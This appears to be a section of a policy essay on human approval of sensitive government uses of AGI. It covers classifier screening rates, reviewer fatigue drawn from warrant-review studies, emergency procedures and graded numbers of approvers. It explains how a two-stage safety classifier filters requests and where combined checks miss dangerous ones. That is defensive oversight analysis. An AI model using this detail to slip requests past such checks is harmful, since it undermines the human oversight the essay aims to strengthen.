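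Some kinds of screening can achieve the rates in the first two rows. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes software that checks conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with dangerous material, particularly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Over one month, the software refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries. An earlier version had raised such refusals by 0.38 per cent. An approval trigger would probably do worse, because a request for nerve gas is easier to recognise than a plan to weaken the courts. The third row uses the 5 per cent assumed for a list in the earlier comparison of "either" and "both" tests.

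Anthropic's software keeps the rate of false alarms low by working in two stages. A check that needs little computing power examines every exchange, and a more powerful classifier examines only those that the first check flags. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it does not refuse anything. If it flagged 5 per cent of a million harmless requests and the second stage cleared 99 per cent of those, 500 would remain for the approvers. But a request reaches the approvers only if both stages flag it, so if each stage independently caught 90 per cent of dangerous requests, together they would catch only 81 per cent.

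### Approval by habit

The workload table assumes that approvers spend ten minutes reading each request. American judges reviewing search warrants spend much less. *Unwarranted Warrants?*, a study in the *Harvard Law Review*, examined 33,465 applications that Utah police submitted electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when a judge opened and decided each application. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93 per cent of applications at the first attempt and more than 98 per cent eventually.

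A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because police might apply only when they have a good case and the law requires just a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence. The reading times are more worrying because their correlation with application length was extremely weak, according to UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026). The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. Electronic filing probably did not cause this, since a 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

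AGI approvers would face the same temptation if the state employed too few of them. Three people who each had to read every request in an eight-hour day would have 58 seconds for each of 500 requests, or about six seconds for each of 5,000. Even with enough staff, few of the requests they read would be dangerous. Suppose five dangerous requests arrive each day and the classifier catches four. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, one in 126 of the requests that reach approvers is dangerous, and an approver who reads 48 a day meets one every two or three working days. At 0.5 per cent the share falls to one in 1,251, so the same approver would read harmless requests for about five weeks between dangerous ones and could easily stop expecting to find any.

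Three signatures may help less than they seem to, because an approver who sees two signatures already on the form may assume that the others read it carefully. If the approvers work independently, and each skims half of the requests and approves whatever they skim, the chance that all three skim a given request is only 12.5 per cent. They should therefore vote without seeing one another's decisions. Planted test requests, suggested earlier for checking classifiers, would also help. One among every 50 or so real requests would give each approver something to find about once a day and reveal who had stopped reading.

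Some Utah judges were also 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than colleagues in the same district, and some took seven times longer to review one. If a ministry could choose its approvers, it would learn which ones approve more readily and ask them. Drawing approvers at random would prevent this.

Another remedy is to cap the number of requests each approver reads and make the rest wait. HMRC did something similar when it restarted its child benefit search in March 2026, opening only 50 new cases a week at first and 100 a week from the second half of April. Under a cap, false alarms delay the ministries' requests, which gives the ministries a reason to help improve the classifier. Each ministry should have its own share of the queue, or one could delay the others by flooding it.

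### When a request cannot wait

Approvers could read the evacuation request in ten minutes, but finding three of them at 3 a.m. might take much longer. Keeping three approvers on duty around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week, or about 13 people working 40 hours each. That is a small expense for a state that runs an AGI project, and it removes the most common excuse for skipping the vote.

Better still, the approvers could vote on an evacuation plan months before any flood. They would decide which phone data the system may use, who may see it and when access ends. Officials could then start the plan once the river reached a set height, which is a good condition because anyone can check the gauge reading afterwards.

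For unplanned emergencies, one approver could permit a use for 24 hours, after which the system would stop unless the others agreed. This is risky for uses that do harm within a day, and a leader who wants to seize power has good reason to declare an emergency. An AGI project could withhold the 24-hour procedure from requests that meet the effect standard, as PPD-20 did with its emergency power over cyber operations, and offer it for those covered only by the list or the threshold. The evacuation could then begin at once, but the plan to reorganise the courts would have to wait for a full vote.

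The drones are the hardest case, because a government will say it needs them immediately whether it faces a terrorist attack or a large peaceful protest. Forethought's proposals include geofencing, which uses software to confine a weapon to a permitted area. The panel could approve the command software once, for up to 20 drones per officer and only outside the area around parliament and the main squares. The police could then respond to an attack elsewhere without a vote, but would need one to exceed either limit. Forethought worries that rules on government AI may slow its adoption, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. These limits would not hinder the police in an emergency that stays within them, but the police would need a vote before using the drones against an attack on parliament.

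### More approvers for graver uses

Davidson and colleagues suggested requiring more approvers for larger changes in military objectives. The same idea could reduce the workload across a whole AGI project. Suppose the classifier sends 500 requests a day to the approvers and grades them by how much harm they could do and how easily somebody could reverse it:

| Grade | Requests a day | Approvers for each | Minutes per approver | Person-hours a day |
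|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 450 | 1 | 10 | 75 |
| Middle | 45 | 3 | 10 | 22.5 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 60 | 25 |

The total is 122.5 person-hours, about half of the 250 needed when three people read everything. The most serious requests now get an hour from each of five people. Under the combined trigger, one approver could do the check on the energy purchase and the disease simulation and pass on anything suspicious. The fraud search would need three approvers, and the court plan, the drones and the advice about the electoral commission would need five. The top grade has to stay small so that each approver can keep spending an hour on each request. O'Keefe notes that the US Senate arguably already has too many appointments to confirm.

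Extra approvers also cause more wrongful refusals. If every approver must consent and each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests, three approvers will block 14 per cent of them and five will block 23 per cent. The top grade could allow one dissent. With five approvers, that would reduce wrongful refusals to about 2 per cent, but a dangerous request would then need to fool only four people.

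Grading adds another classification that a ministry can try to influence. The ministry would describe its project as small and reversible, just as it would describe a search as research. One protection is to let any approver raise a request's grade but let nobody lower it alone. Another is to start a project at a small scale with few approvers and require more as it grows. O'Keefe imagines Congress doing something similar, widening a deployment's permitted scope as it gained confidence in the system.

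A single approver is also the easiest to pressure. When Homeland Security asked the IRS for more than 7 million home addresses in 2025, the IRS's top lawyer, Andrew De Mello, replied that the request did not comply with the law. Asher-Schapiro reports that De Mello was out of the post two days after refusing. A request on that scale would need at least three approvers under any sensible grading, but the president could have replaced all three as quickly as one if they could be dismissed at will. Approvers at every grade therefore need fixed terms, and at the highest grade some should come from outside the executive.
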